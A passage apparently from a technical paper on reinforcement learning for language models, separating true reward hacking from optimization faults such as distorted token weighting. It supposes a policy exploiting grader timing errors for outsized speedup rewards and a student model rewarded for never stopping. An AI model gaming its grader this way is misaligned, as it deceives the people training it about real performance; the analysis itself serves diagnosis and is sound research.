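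The narrower definition of reward hacking, in which the trained reward rises while the true objective falls (Arunkumar and colleagues), is more useful for diagnosis. A distorted token weight can affect the update without raising any response's score, so it need not meet this definition. Rescoring saved responses with a better grader would not reveal this fault, and closing a loophole would not fix it, because the repair has to change how the trainer weights tokens. Objective-level hacking is therefore better classed as an optimization pathology, despite its name.

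Numerical artifacts can still produce exploits when they affect the score. Liu and colleagues capped the speedup at 3 partly because rare timing errors could otherwise produce enormous rewards. If a policy learned to write programs that trigger such errors, it would be exploiting the grader, even though the loophole came from a faulty measurement. The disagreement over stop tokens is the same kind of fault. It begins as an implementation mistake, but it reaches the student through the teacher's score, which is higher for a student that never stops than for one that finishes its answer.
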